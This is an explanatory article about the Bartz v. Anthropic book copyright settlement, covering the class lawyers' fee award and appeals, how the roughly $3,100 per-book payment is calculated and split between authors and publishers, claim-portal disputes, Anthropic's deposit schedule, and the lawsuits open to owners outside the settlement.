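The two firms had taken the case on contingency, so they would have earned nothing if the owners had lost. They also paid the costs of the case as it went along and said they might have to advance up to $15 million for the notice and claims process. Anthropic had hired four of the world's largest law firms and a specialist one. No court had ruled on fair use or certified a class in an AI copyright case. Chhabria's ruling for Meta showed how easily the authors could have lost.

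Martínez-Olguín accepted most of this. She called the issues complex and novel and recognised a real risk that the lawyers would get nothing. She disagreed about how much that risk was worth, and didn't explain why she settled on 3.75 instead of, say, 3 or 5.

The lawyers cited cases in which judges had approved multipliers of 8.3 and 15.6. Those cases were in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, with funds of $350 million and $100 million, so they offer little guidance for a $1.5 billion fund in California. Martínez-Olguín looked at large settlements in her own court, where the multiplier was 1.99 in a Facebook privacy case and 2.5 in a case about technology workers' pay.

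Alsup had once awarded Lieff Cabraser a multiplier of 5.5 in a case against the bank Wells Fargo. But the firm had taken that case through a trial and defended two appeals, while the Anthropic case settled about a year after it began.

The best example the class's lawyers cited was a settlement for college athletes, whose lawyers received 20 per cent of a $1.976 billion fund. The judge in that case didn't check the fee against a lodestar, but at the May hearing the class's lawyers told Martínez-Olguín that the multiplier had been 3.3 or 3.4. That means the athletes' lawyers put in roughly $118 million of billable time, more than four times as much as the lawyers in *Bartz*. Applying the same multiplier in *Bartz* would give a fee slightly below the one the lawyers got.

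They also said that Anthropic wanted a low fee to discourage good lawyers from suing it again. That is plausible, since a smaller fee saved the company nothing in this case, but it doesn't help a judge decide the right fee.

A lodestar has a drawback too. It bases the fee on hours worked, so a firm that gets a good result quickly has fewer hours to multiply than one that takes longer to get the same result. Martínez-Olguín answered that a positive multiplier rewards efficiency, but it does so only if judges give higher multipliers to faster lawyers.

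### Objections to the fee

The order lists eight people whose objections touched on the fee. Sappington wanted it cut by 98.8 per cent because the settlement was that far below a supposed maximum of $250,000 a work, though the real maximum is $150,000. Sappington and Sills assumed that the lawyers had asked for the full 25 per cent. Werner thought the lawyers should get less because the settlement papers had no instructions for filing electronically.

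Story argued more persuasively that the fee had little to do with the work and implied excessive hourly rates. Martínez-Olguín found the lawyers' ordinary rates reasonable, but she rejected a 12.5 per cent fee for a reason close to Story's. She still overruled all the fee objections, partly because she had already reduced the award. She also wrote that the objectors did not appreciate how class actions are financed, which seems harsh on Story.

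### The holdback, expenses and service awards

About a third of the hours behind the fee were forecasts, so Martínez-Olguín is withholding 10 per cent of the fee, about $10.2 million, until the parties account for the payments to owners. The lawyers had offered to wait for that money. She added that if their time turns out to be worth less than $27,082,963 at 2025 rates, they must say so, and she may keep back some or all of the $10.2 million. This probably won't happen, because by mid-March 2026 they had used 5,138.5 of the 11,891 hours forecast.

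The lawyers will receive the rest in instalments. The agreement ties these to Anthropic's payments into the fund, but the lawyers had promised Alsup that they would be paid only as the copyright owners were paid.

The judge also reimbursed $2,635,197 in expenses and set aside $18.22 million for future costs, most of it for JND. The lawyers need her permission to spend any of that reserve.

Bartz's company, Graeber and Johnson's company had each asked for a $50,000 service award, an extra payment for representing the class. Martínez-Olguín called that sum unreasonable and gave them $15,000 each. She accepted that the three authors had sat for depositions, travelled to San Francisco for hearings and helped to edit the claim form. But the technology workers who received $80,000 and $120,000 in the earlier case had risked retaliation at work, and nobody had shown that these authors faced a similar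 risk.

No one had objected to the $50,000 awards. Cutting them saved $105,000, or about 24 cents for each book claimed by April, so it made almost no difference to the other owners.

### The firms that Alsup had not appointed

Alsup appointed only Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser to represent the class. The $75 million in the first request was for these three firms:

- Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard (CDAS), a copyright firm that worked with authors and their organisations
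- Edelson
- Oppenheim + Zebrak, which worked with Edelson for the publishers under the title Publishers' Coordination Counsel

The publishers' law firms, Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, came in because Alsup widened the class. The authors' lawyers had proposed a class that left publishers out, but he included every owner of the right to reproduce a book. Class counsel then sought help from the publishing industry. They say the two firms helped prepare the Works List, found publishers who could testify at the trial, worked with experts and helped secure the settlement.

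According to class counsel, CDAS had been involved from the start. It advised on fair use and on who owned the books, helped the authors respond to Anthropic's demands for evidence, and later worked on authors' claims, the Works List and the plan for dividing the money.

At the hearing on 8 September 2025, Alsup had warned that there would be "not one penny paid to any lawyer except class counsel". When Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey asked for a chance to raise the matter again, Alsup softened this to "probably never" and said the additional lawyers were "proceeding at their risk".

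He was much angrier in his written response to the request, *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He called three of the firms "interlopers" and calculated that the request would pay them about 11, 14 and 96 times their normal billings, while the two appointed firms would get about 8 times theirs. The lawyers had presented only a combined multiplier of 9.32.

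He gave several reasons for refusing. He had never checked the firms for conflicts of interest. The appointed lawyers could have done most of the work themselves. Publishers would normally pay their own lawyers, so paying those lawyers from the fund would give some class members a better deal than others. And owners could not have learned from the notice that additional firms would want a share.

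Alsup also saw a "genuine danger" that class counsel had promised the firms large fees to keep publishers and authors in the settlement, which Anthropic could cancel if too many owners opted out. He cited no direct evidence of such a deal. He ordered every firm to keep its emails and to declare any arrangement to share fees or to give some class members more than others. He also suggested that his successor appoint an independent lawyer to investigate, perhaps Harold McElhinny, who was already overseeing the exchange of evidence.

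A week later all the firms denied agreeing to share fees with any party or class member. Nobody appears to have tested those denials. In her approval order, Martínez-Olguín mentions no investigation and says she saw no sign of collusion.

Alsup got at least one fact wrong when he wrote that CDAS had not formally appeared in the case until the day before the September 2025 hearing. Class counsel replied that the court had admitted CDAS partner Scott Sholder to the case a year earlier. Alsup was also a little unfair in suggesting that the fee request came as a complete surprise. In September, class counsel had told him that the additional lawyers would receive nothing "except as may be awarded by this Court", which at least hinted that they might ask. Class counsel did not tell him then how much they might ask for, or that the lawyers had agreed on percentages.

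In the memorandum, Alsup left the request for his successor, Martínez-Olguín, to decide. In a short footnote, she adopted his reasons and refused to pay the three firms. She also disallowed $340,000 that unappointed lawyers had contributed to the cost of the case.

### The appeals

Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak filed a notice of appeal on 18 August 2026, the day before the deadline, and CDAS filed a separate one. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, pointed out that the first notice covered the whole judgment, even though the firms said they intended to focus on fees.

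*Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) nevertheless treated the notice as an appeal about fees alone, which would not delay payments to owners. Class counsel and Anthropic evidently read it the same way.

CDAS was more explicit, writing in a notice that Writer Beware quotes that it "does not seek to alter the total amount of attorneys' fees awarded". Any money it wins would presumably come from Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser. The publishers' firms could ask for a share of the same award or for an additional payment from the fund, and that payment would leave less for the owners.

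Lawyers who helped a class can be entitled to a fee even if the court never appointed them. Class counsel's March filing quotes a Ninth Circuit decision in a Volkswagen case, in which the court wrote that "even non-class counsel can be entitled to attorneys' fees". Maatman and Donoho (2025), in *California Federal Court Orders Disclosure Of Side Deals*, took Alsup's memorandum to show that only appointed class counsel may be eligible, which goes too far as a general rule.

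The three firms still have a difficult case, because trial judges have a lot of discretion over fees and Alsup gave reasons besides the firms' lack of an appointment. CDAS seems to have a stronger case than the other two because it did some of its work long before Alsup's warning, whereas the publishers' firms joined shortly before the settlement. Both appeals appear to still be pending at the Ninth Circuit, which rarely decides a case within four months.

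## How much is each book paid, who shares it, and when?

The settlement pays the rights holders of each claimed book about $3,100 in total. An author with a current publisher usually gets half, and an author who owns all the rights gets the full amount. The settlement's administrator, JND, began paying roughly the first 70 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. It can pay the rest only after Anthropic makes its last deposit. That deposit was due by September 2027, but Anthropic's stock market listing appears to have brought it forward to December 2026.

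### The amount for each book

The formula is short:

payment per work = net settlement fund ÷ number of claimed works

The net settlement fund is what remains of the $1.5 billion after the court's deductions. Paragraph 1.35 of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* gives every claimed work an equal amount, so a bestselling thriller receives the same as an academic monograph that sold few copies.

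The novelist Courtney Milan worked out the fund from the July approval order, and Writer Beware published the result.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fee | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for future costs | −$18,220,000 |
| Service awards to the three class representatives | −$45,000 |
| Net settlement fund | $1,377,538,692 |

The deductions add up to $122,461,308. Milan divided the remainder by the 440,490 works that owners had claimed by April, which gives about $3,127 a work. By the May hearing the count had reached 447,576, a claims rate of 92.77 per cent. Dividing the same remainder by that count gives a better estimate, about $3,078 a work. Another 1,000 claimed works would reduce each payment by only about $7.

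Neither figure includes interest. JND holds Anthropic's deposits in an escrow account that had earned nearly $25 million by early September (Hershberger, 2026, *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*). That adds about $56 a work before tax. If JND spends less than the $18.22 million reserve, the remainder should go to owners too.

In the spring, some owners had expected much more. By 19 March, owners had claimed only 264,809 works. The class's lawyers were then asking for a larger fee, which would have left about $1.291 billion for owners, or $4,876 a work. By mid-April the number of claimed works had risen by about 66 per cent while the fund stayed the same size, and the Authors Guild told its members that the payment would be nearer $2,931.

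The $4,876 forecast was unrealistic because it could be right only if nobody else filed in the last 11 days, and the lawyers were still expecting claims from some of the largest owners. The judge's cuts in July added about $196 a work, which accounts for most of the difference between the Guild's $2,931 and Milan's $3,127.

### How owners divide it

The claim form offered a default 50/50 split between author and publisher for trade books (fiction and nonfiction for general readers) and university press books, as long as the publisher still holds exclusive rights. Co-authors share the author's half. If one publisher has the exclusive rights to the hardback and another to the paperback, they share the publisher's half. The Authors Guild advises authors to assume equal shares within each half unless their contracts set different shares.

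Authors who self-published a book receive the full payment for it. So do authors whose rights have reverted, meaning the publisher has returned them, usually because the book went out of print or its sales fell below a level set in the contract.

Educational books have no default split. Most trade contracts set out how the author and publisher will divide any money they recover from a copyright infringer, but few textbook contracts do. Textbook authors often transfer their whole copyright to the publisher and keep only the right to royalties. According to the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026), many educational publishers argue that the royalty rate should therefore decide the split. An author with a 10 per cent royalty would then get 10 per cent of the payment, and the publisher would get 90 per cent.

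The table applies these rules to four invented books. The totals use $3,078 a work, before interest, and the last column uses the first instalment of $2,203.56.

| Book | Each author's total | Publisher's total | Each author's first instalment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel with one author and a current publisher | $1,539 | $1,539 | $1,101.78 |
| A trade history by two authors, with a current publisher | $770 | $1,539 | $550.89 |
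| A textbook, if a 10 per cent royalty rate decides the split | $308 | $2,770 | $220.36 |
| A self-published novel, or one whose rights reverted in 2015 | $3,078 | Nothing | $2,203.56 |

JND pays each owner separately, by bank transfer or cheque, so an author's share doesn't pass through the publisher's accounts. Literary agents have no share because they don't own rights in the books they sell. An agent who wants a commission has to ask the author for it. The Guild thinks an agent should not claim one if their contract covers only money paid through the publisher.

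An author who is relying on the publisher's claim forfeits the share if JND can't reach the author or gets no response.

### Should publishers get half?

Bloomsbury, the London publisher of the Harry Potter books, told the stock market in July that 14,087 of its titles were on the Works List, according to The Next Web's *Bloomsbury among publishers in line for payout from Anthropic’s $1.5bn copyright settlement*. Writer Beware put Bloomsbury's share at $21.1 million, based on $1,500 a title. If Bloomsbury received half of a $3,078 payment for each title, its share would be about $21.7 million. Both figures assume that somebody claimed every title and that Bloomsbury is owed exactly half of each payment, so the actual amount may be quite different.

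(Irish Legal News' *UK*, a short report on the announcement, has Bloomsbury dividing "its share" equally with its authors. That would leave the company with only a quarter. The announcement describes an equal division of the whole payment for each work.)

Many authors resented the news because they had written the books and thought that piracy and AI training had done more harm to them than to their publishers. One complained that a publisher had failed to register three of the author's books, which kept them out of the settlement, and was now taking half the money for the two it had registered. Writer Beware called publishers the big winners and the 50/50 figure "somewhat arbitrary". NPR reported in July that some authors considered even the full payment small next to the threat they saw from AI companies.

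The publishers' legal case is fairly strong, however. A publisher with exclusive rights owns the right that the class accused Anthropic of infringing. Trade contracts commonly divide money from infringement suits equally, and the default split follows that practice. Bloomberg Government's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reports that the lawyers made the split optional because they could not review every contract.

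Educational publishers are claiming 75 to 90 per cent of the payment by treating it like ordinary book income. If trade publishers had done the same, which was the likely alternative, many novelists might have received a few hundred dollars instead of about $1,500.

Under an equal split, Bloomsbury's thousands of authors together receive as much as the company does. Its total looks disproportionate mainly because it goes to one company, so its size is a poor argument against the default split.

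The publisher of an out-of-print book may have stopped selling it years ago and still be entitled to half the payment, because the author never asked for the rights back. Few authors had any reason to ask, since the rights to an old book often seemed worthless until the settlement. The Guild has asked publishers to withdraw their claims on books that have not sold a copy in more than ten years, but the settlement doesn't require them to.

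At least one company, Wizards of the Coast, has given up settlement money it could have kept. Wizards, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, owns about 400 of the listed novels and game books outright because their writers produced them under work-for-hire contracts, which make the company, not the writer, the legal author. Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software, reports that Wizards is giving the writers its share, which comes to about $1.2 million.

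Amazon's publishing arm may have done something similar. Victoria Strauss, who writes Writer Beware and has published two books with Amazon, wrote in a comment on the July article that, as Strauss understood it, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had assigned its share to authors to avoid a conflict of interest.

### Wrong claims in the September notices

In the first days of September 2026, JND sent notices linking to the allocation portal, a website where owners could check the shares claimed for each book and ask for changes. Within days, authors were reporting the same two problems to Writer Beware.

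Some authors found that a publisher had claimed half or all of the payment for a book whose rights had reverted, although the publisher should normally get nothing in that case. One author found such claims on 16 books and another on 11. Strauss listed 28 publishers and imprints that authors had named for this, including Bloomsbury and all five of the largest US trade publishers. Other authors learned that their publisher had claimed the full payment for a book still in print, when its default share is half. These publishers included Kensington, Scholastic and several university presses.

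Most of the 100 per cent claims seem to have been mistakes with paperwork. Publishers with many books had filed in bulk, and Kensington's chief executive, Steven Zacharius, told an author that there had been a "misunderstanding" about how to fill in the bulk form. On about 10 September, JND wrote to affected authors that certain publishers had meant to choose the default and that it was changing their claims. That some of the publishers were small university presses with little to gain also suggests error and not greed. (Wizards of the Coast was on the list too, but it owned its books outright, so its claims may have been correct.)

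Mistaken claims on reverted books had a different cause. Publishers should have records of the rights they have returned, but Strauss suspected that many kept poor records or did not check them. George Sandison of Titan Books said the company had tried to remove reverted titles from its bulk claim and wanted to know which ones it had missed. Several HarperCollins authors said the publisher had corrected its claims on many reverted books by 8 September.

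Literary agencies also appeared in the portal, with claims of 15 to 25 per cent. Several said they had never filed a claim. One agent thought publishers had copied the agency's name from the part of the contract about where to send an author's money.

One author found that a stranger had claimed the full payment for several of the author's books. A finance company emailed authors offering to buy their claims for up to $1,500 a book. That was roughly what a claim was worth to an author who split the payment equally with a publisher. A self-published author who accepted would have given up more than $3,000 to get at most half that amount a few months early.

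#### Which reversions count

Some publishers' claims on books whose rights had reverted to the author were valid. The settlement compensates whoever owned the rights when Anthropic copied the book, and it treats 10 August 2022 as the download date for every book. The Guild says an author whose rights reverted before that date should normally get the full payment. If the rights reverted later, the publisher may still be entitled to half.

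An author who got the rights to a novel back from its publisher in 2015 should receive the full $3,078. If the author got them back in 2024, the publisher can claim $1,539 because it held the rights in August 2022, even though it no longer has any connection with the book. The rule makes legal sense, but as Writer Beware complained, it would have helped to explain it while authors were filling in their forms, not five months after the deadline.

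Proving an old reversion can be hard. The Guild told authors to upload the publisher's letter returning the rights or, if they didn't have it, a copy of their own request. Authors with neither could upload a signed statement explaining why they believed the rights had reverted. Some publishers were willing to be flexible, but an author without documents has to rely on the publisher's goodwill or on the special master.

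### How owners settle a disagreement

JND does not pay anyone for a book while its owners disagree about the shares, but the owners don't lose the money. The process has three stages.

1. The owners try to agree among themselves. The extension from 30 to 60 days, which the Guild reported on 17 September, followed the wave of mistaken claims.
2. If they can't agree, JND contacts them and looks for a compromise. An author can ask it to pass on a note to the publisher, or to get a copy of the contract, according to Pawlak.
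3. If that fails too, the special master, Theodore Cheng, makes the final decision.

Authors Guild members can have the Guild's lawyers represent them before Cheng. Other authors have to hire a lawyer or represent themselves, often over less than $2,000.

Disputes like the one over the *For Dummies* guides may end up with Cheng. An author of many of the books commented on Writer Beware's article that their publisher, Wiley, was claiming 90 per cent, even for out-of-print titles. Wiley had replied that it considered the guides educational because they are instructive and it invests heavily in producing them. The author would get $1,539 a book under the default split and about $308 under Wiley's.

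The settlement website defines an educational publisher as one that specialises in works for teaching students and professionals, distributed through educational and professional markets. Wiley publishes many textbooks, so it may well fit the first half of that definition. But ordinary bookshops sell *For Dummies* guides to general readers, so the author seems to have the better argument about distribution. Strauss had heard the same complaint from several other *For Dummies* authors.

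The extra 30 days did not fix the portal's technical problems. Authors entered corrections, then came back and found the old figures still there. Writer Beware, citing Publishers Lunch, explained in November that staff had to review every change by hand. Nobody had told claimants this, so many kept entering the same correction.

On 13 November JND updated the portal with the changes it had received by 2 November and marked the books it was about to pay. Owners had until 20 November to dispute a payment, and a new dispute took the book out of the first round. Owners who accepted the shares didn't have to do anything, but in her post *Anthropic Settlement* (2026), the author Shelley Powers complained that the 13 November notice emphasized disagreeing so much that readers might think they had to act to get paid.

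Class counsel will eventually publish the name of every claimant and the total each received, according to Pawlak. The accounting won't show which payments the special master decided, so authors will have trouble finding out how he treated books like theirs.

### Anthropic's four deposits

Owners are getting their money in parts because Anthropic is paying the settlement in parts. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* sets out four deposits.

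| Deposit | Amount | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| First | $300 million | 2 October 2025, five business days after preliminary approval |
| Second | $300 million | 27 July 2026, five business days after final approval |
| Third | $450 million plus interest | 25 September 2026 |
| Fourth | $450 million plus interest | 25 September 2027 |

The last two deposits earn interest from preliminary approval, at the rate the US government pays to borrow for three months, which compensates owners at least partly for the wait. If Anthropic misses a deposit, it has 30 days to catch up. After that the interest rate rises by nine percentage points, and after 90 days the entire unpaid balance becomes due.

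The third and fourth deposits are due earlier if Anthropic raises a large amount of money, such as through a private funding round of at least $5 billion or an initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares on a stock market) that raises at least $10 billion. The parties excluded the $13 billion round that Anthropic announced just before the settlement.

Hershberger reported that Anthropic had deposited $1.05 billion by 4 September 2026. This equals the first three deposits combined, so Anthropic made the third at least three weeks before its deadline.

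### The first payments

Class counsel told the court in September that the first instalment would be about $2,203.56 a work. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15*, the lawyers based this on the $1.083 billion, including interest, that they expected to have in escrow by then.

They evidently set money aside for disputed books too. The $1.083 billion, minus all $122 million in deductions, is enough to pay $2,203.56 for each of about 436,000 works, nearly all of those claimed. So an author whose book is in dispute should later get the same amount everyone else got in November.

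The Authors Guild warned members in its *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that the payments planned for late November would be only about 70 per cent of what they were due.

The payments went out. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Verge that Milan had received one by 26 November. Entangled Text also reported that week that money was reaching authors. The firmest evidence is Bloomsbury's announcement on 7 December that it had received £7.2 million ($9.3 million) as its first payment, reported in EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). There is little reason to doubt the figure, because a listed company has to be careful about what it tells investors.

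Bloomsbury's payment also gives a rough idea of how many books are still waiting. A publisher with a half share receives $1,101.78 a title in the first round, so $9.3 million would cover about 8,400 titles, or around 60 per cent of the 14,087 that Bloomsbury has on the Works List. The payment covered even fewer if Bloomsbury received more than half for some of its academic books. Some of the remaining titles may be books that nobody claimed or whose rights had reverted. Disputes and missing payment details probably account for many of the others.

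Neither JND nor the lawyers have given a total for the first round. Faisal writes that it covered nearly 450,000 works, all undisputed. That can't be right, because owners had claimed roughly that many works in total, and JND left out the disputed ones.

A cheque becomes void if the owner does not cash it within 90 days. The money stays in the fund, and JND divides it among the owners who collected their payments. Any remainder can go to an outside recipient, such as a charity, only if the amount is too small to be worth distributing and the court approves.

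### The stock market listing and the last $450 million

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, according to Faisal. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) puts the offering at more than eight times the $10 billion that triggers early payment. Neither site is a major news organisation, but the agreement supports their conclusion, because it makes the fourth deposit due within 30 days if an IPO of that size follows the third.

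Faisal gives the deadline as about 19 December. It may be slightly later, because the agreement counts from the final closing of the offering, when the buyers pay for their shares, usually a day or more after trading begins. Either way, the listing makes the deposit due about nine months earlier.

According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, owners will receive the second instalment after Anthropic's final payment, but in late November the site still gave no date. Faisal reports that the Guild expects the money to go out quickly once Anthropic has paid.

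ChatGPT Is Eating the World estimates the second instalment at about $930 a work. If the first payment was exactly 70 per cent of the total, the second would be about $944. By these estimates, each work would receive between $3,130 and $3,150 in total, slightly more than the $3,078 in the table because the estimates include interest. The total could fall slightly if the publishers' law firms win their appeal and the court pays them from the fund.

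The second deposit may arrive before some authors have received anything from the first three. According to Faisal, the Guild warned in November that many publishers were still contesting authors' shares of out-of-print books. JND will not pay for those books until the owners agree or Cheng decides.

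## What can owners outside the settlement still do?

Owners outside the settlement can still sue Anthropic, because the release covers only listed works whose owners stayed in. A suit could bring far more than the settlement pays, or nothing, depending largely on when the owner registered the work and whether the three-year limit on copyright suits has run out.

| Owner | Claims the owner keeps | Main obstacles |
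|---|---|---|
| Opted out of the settlement | Piracy, scanning, training and anything Claude produces | The time limit, and years of litigation |
| Owns a book that Anthropic downloaded but that is not on the Works List | The same claims | The time limit and, for most, no statutory damages |
| Owns a work that was never at issue in the class, such as a song | Whatever the facts support | Proving what Anthropic copied without the settlement's list |

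### The suits by owners who opted out

By July 2026, about a third of the writers who opted out were suing, according to Writer Beware. None of their cases has reached trial.

| Suit | Plaintiffs | Filed | Damages sought | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cambronne* (first called *Carreyrou*) and four related suits | John Carreyrou and other authors, Chicken Soup for the Soul, Cognella, Cruz, Kwon | From December 2025 | Up to $150,000 a work | P. Casey Pitts, Northern California |
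| *Gilbert* | One author | May 2026 | Full statutory damages for one book | Judge Mastroianni, Massachusetts |
| *Shakespeare* | 102 authors, estates and publishers | June 2026 | Up to $150,000 a work for 875 works | P. Casey Pitts, Northern California |

Carreyrou, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist, and five other authors sued first. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reported that their complaint named six AI companies. They later added Apple and Nvidia, and one of the six authors has since dropped out. The authors filed together with separate claims, not as a class action.

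ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm that recruits authors for suits against several companies at once, advertised damages of up to $750,000 a work, the $150,000 maximum multiplied by five defendants. But in June 2026 Pitts split up the case and kept only the claims against Anthropic, because the authors had not shown that the companies' conduct came from a common transaction or occurrence, according to the Daily Journal's *Authors must pursue AI copyright claims separately, judge rules* (2026).

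ClaimsHero also told authors that more than 1,000 writers and publishers had signed up to "potentially" pursue a case. Only 350 opt-outs were valid, so most of those people can't sue Anthropic over a listed book. They may still have claims over unlisted books or against other companies.

The largest suit is named after Sir Tom Shakespeare, a British sociologist. His fellow plaintiffs include Atari's co-founder Nolan Bushnell and Laura Esquivel, whom Martínez-Olguín later allowed to leave the settlement. In their *Complaint for Damages Based on Copyright Infringement* (2026), the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, Amodei and Mann of downloading their books and uploading them to other BitTorrent users. They call any later use for AI training "irrelevant". That is sensible after Alsup's ruling, because it keeps the case focused on the conduct he refused to excuse.

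A court awards damages per work, so the uploading claim doesn't double the possible damages. But Anthropic would find it harder to argue that giving books to strangers is fair use than that copying them for its own research is. The plaintiffs also want Anthropic to destroy its infringing copies under the court's supervision, while the settlement relies on written confirmation from the company.

The suit covered nearly 500 works when the lawyers filed it and 875 by October, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026). Those 875 works would bring $131 million at $150,000 each, or about $656,000 at the ordinary minimum of $750 each.

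Daniel Gilbert is suing in Massachusetts without a lawyer. Under his publishing contract with Wiley, if Wiley pursues an infringer, the two split the proceeds equally after Wiley recovers its expenses. If Wiley declines his request to pursue one, he can sue at his own expense and keep all the proceeds. Gilbert gave Wiley 30 days to decide and heard nothing. Wiley later told him it had filed a settlement claim, but the claim was moot because he had opted out. He argues that Wiley therefore has no right to a share. The contract seems to favour him, although Wiley could argue that its settlement claim counted as pursuing the infringer. The parties have until 26 November 2027 to file motions that could decide the case, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge sets a schedule in an opt-out author's solo suit* (2026).

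### What Anthropic says in its defence

Pitts will hear Anthropic's motions to dismiss the California suits on 17 December 2026. He will also consider its request to pause the search for evidence about uploading while the exchange of evidence about its downloads continues. Anthropic says the search about uploading would mean subpoenaing unknown BitTorrent users and reconstructing network activity from 2021 and 2022.

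PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026) summarises Anthropic's case against the *Shakespeare* plaintiffs. Anthropic says the plaintiffs have identified "no work, no recipient, and no completed transfer", and that BitTorrent would have uploaded any pieces automatically. It also says 67 of the works are registered to somebody else. Another eight are on the Works List but not on the approved list of opt-outs, so Anthropic argues that their owners must go back to the *Bartz* court.

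Class members only had to show they owned a listed book. An owner who sues may also have to prove that the book was downloaded and its copyright registered. Three of the *Shakespeare* plaintiffs have already withdrawn part of their claims over ownership.

#### The three-year limit

A copyright owner has three years to sue after a claim arises. Anthropic downloaded the LibGen books in June 2021 and the PiLiMi books in July 2022. The first opt-outs sued in December 2025, more than three years after both downloads. They need a rule that gives them more time, and two might apply.

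Federal courts in California usually start the limitations period when the owner discovered the copying or reasonably should have. Few authors could have known about Anthropic's downloads before *Bartz* exposed them, so this rule looks like the opt-outs' best answer to the argument that they sued too late. Anthropic replies that a single sentence invoking the rule for 875 works is not enough.

Anthropic relied on a paper it had put online on 9 December 2021 in its defense against Carreyrou's group, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic moves to dismiss John Carreyrou's lawsuit filed by 5 authors* (2026). The paper disclosed the company's use of Books3. A three-year deadline running from that date would have passed about a year before the group sued. But the paper could not have disclosed the download of PiLiMi, which had not happened yet.

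A class action can also pause the time limit for suing for people in the proposed class. If the limit ran from the download, the LibGen claims had expired two months before *Bartz* began in August 2024, so a pause could not help them. The PiLiMi claims still had about 11 months left. The *Shakespeare* plaintiffs sued about four months after the opt-out deadline, so a pause lasting until that deadline could have kept their PiLiMi claims within the limit. Anthropic says there was no pause for claims about uploading or a central library, because the *Bartz* complaint did not make them.

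### Why the cases are not before the *Bartz* judge

Anthropic had earlier stressed how much the new suits had in common with *Bartz*. On 25 March 2026, Anthropic (2026) notified Martínez-Olguín that it would ask her to treat the *Carreyrou* and *Chicken Soup* suits as related to her case, a step that can bring overlapping cases before one judge. It said all three challenged the same conduct and asserted the same legal claims. It was waiting to file the request because both suits still named seven other companies, and their separate defences would have come before her too.

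Martínez-Olguín replied on 8 April that Anthropic was free to ask but that the court was "unlikely to relate the cases" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order*, 2026). She didn't explain why, but *Bartz* was nearly over by then, so relating them might have saved little work. *Judge Pitts puts an end to book author John Carreyrou's attempt* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that by June Martínez-Olguín had denied a request to relate some of the suits.

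Judge Pitts, who has the California opt-outs' cases, has not ruled on Anthropic's library. He could follow Alsup and hold that keeping pirated books was not fair use, or adopt Chhabria's more lenient approach to downloads made for training.

### Books that are not on the list

Most owners of unlisted books have little to gain from suing over the downloads. If they registered late or not at all, they can't get statutory damages or make Anthropic pay their lawyers. They would have to prove their losses, or show that some of Anthropic's profits came from copying their book. The loss from one pirated copy may be no more than the price of a book, and filing a federal lawsuit costs several hundred dollars. A law firm working for a share of the award would earn almost nothing.

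Registering a book now would not restore statutory damages for the old downloads, but it would help against a company that first copies the book after registration. Authors whose publishers promised to register their books and failed to may have a more valuable claim against the publisher than against Anthropic.

Some owners of unlisted books are in a much stronger position. A book published in 2010 and registered in 2017 missed the settlement's five-year limit, but its owner can still ask for up to $150,000 in statutory damages, because missing that limit doesn't rule them out. Owners of registered books without an ISBN or ASIN, and owners of qualifying books that the lawyers missed, may have the same right.

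These owners would still have to show that Anthropic had the book. Any pause in the time limit may also help them less, because it probably ended when Alsup left them out of the class in July 2025. If the court counts from discovery, an author who could not have learned of the downloads before Alsup's June 2025 order might have until June 2028 to sue, though Anthropic would probably argue for an earlier date.

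Claims over later conduct have later deadlines. Anthropic began buying and scanning print books in 2024, so the three-year period for suing over those copies had not expired by December 2026, even if it began on the date of the scan. Alsup's fair use ruling doesn't bind these owners.

### Songs and other works outside the case

Music publishers have brought some of the largest claims. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes a $3 billion suit over sheet music and songbooks. On 4 November 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. This appears to be the same suit, since 20,000 songs at $150,000 each comes to $3 billion. The publishers can amend their complaint.

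These owners can also sue over what Claude writes, which the *Bartz* authors did not do. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a 30 October hearing in a separate case about lyrics, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the outputs. BMG, another music company, has a similar claim, and Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss the part about newer Claude models. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) gives a hearing date of 24 February 2027.

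### Was it better to take the money or sue?

The Authors Guild's *Opting out of the Anthropic Settlement* advised authors to be sceptical of promises of $150,000. It cited a study in which the median award was $3,000 a work in cases involving more than 12 works. It also warned that lawyers were asking for 30 or 35 per cent of any award, and that expenses could be $1 million or more.

The table applies those costs to a suit over 875 works, the number in *Shakespeare*. It assumes a 35 per cent fee and $1 million in shared expenses, which comes to $1,143 a work. The plaintiffs' actual terms may differ.

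| Award per work | Left for the owners, per work |
|---|---|
| $750 | Nothing |
| $3,000 | About $810 |
| $10,000 | About $5,360 |
| $30,000 | About $18,360 |
| $150,000 | About $96,360 |

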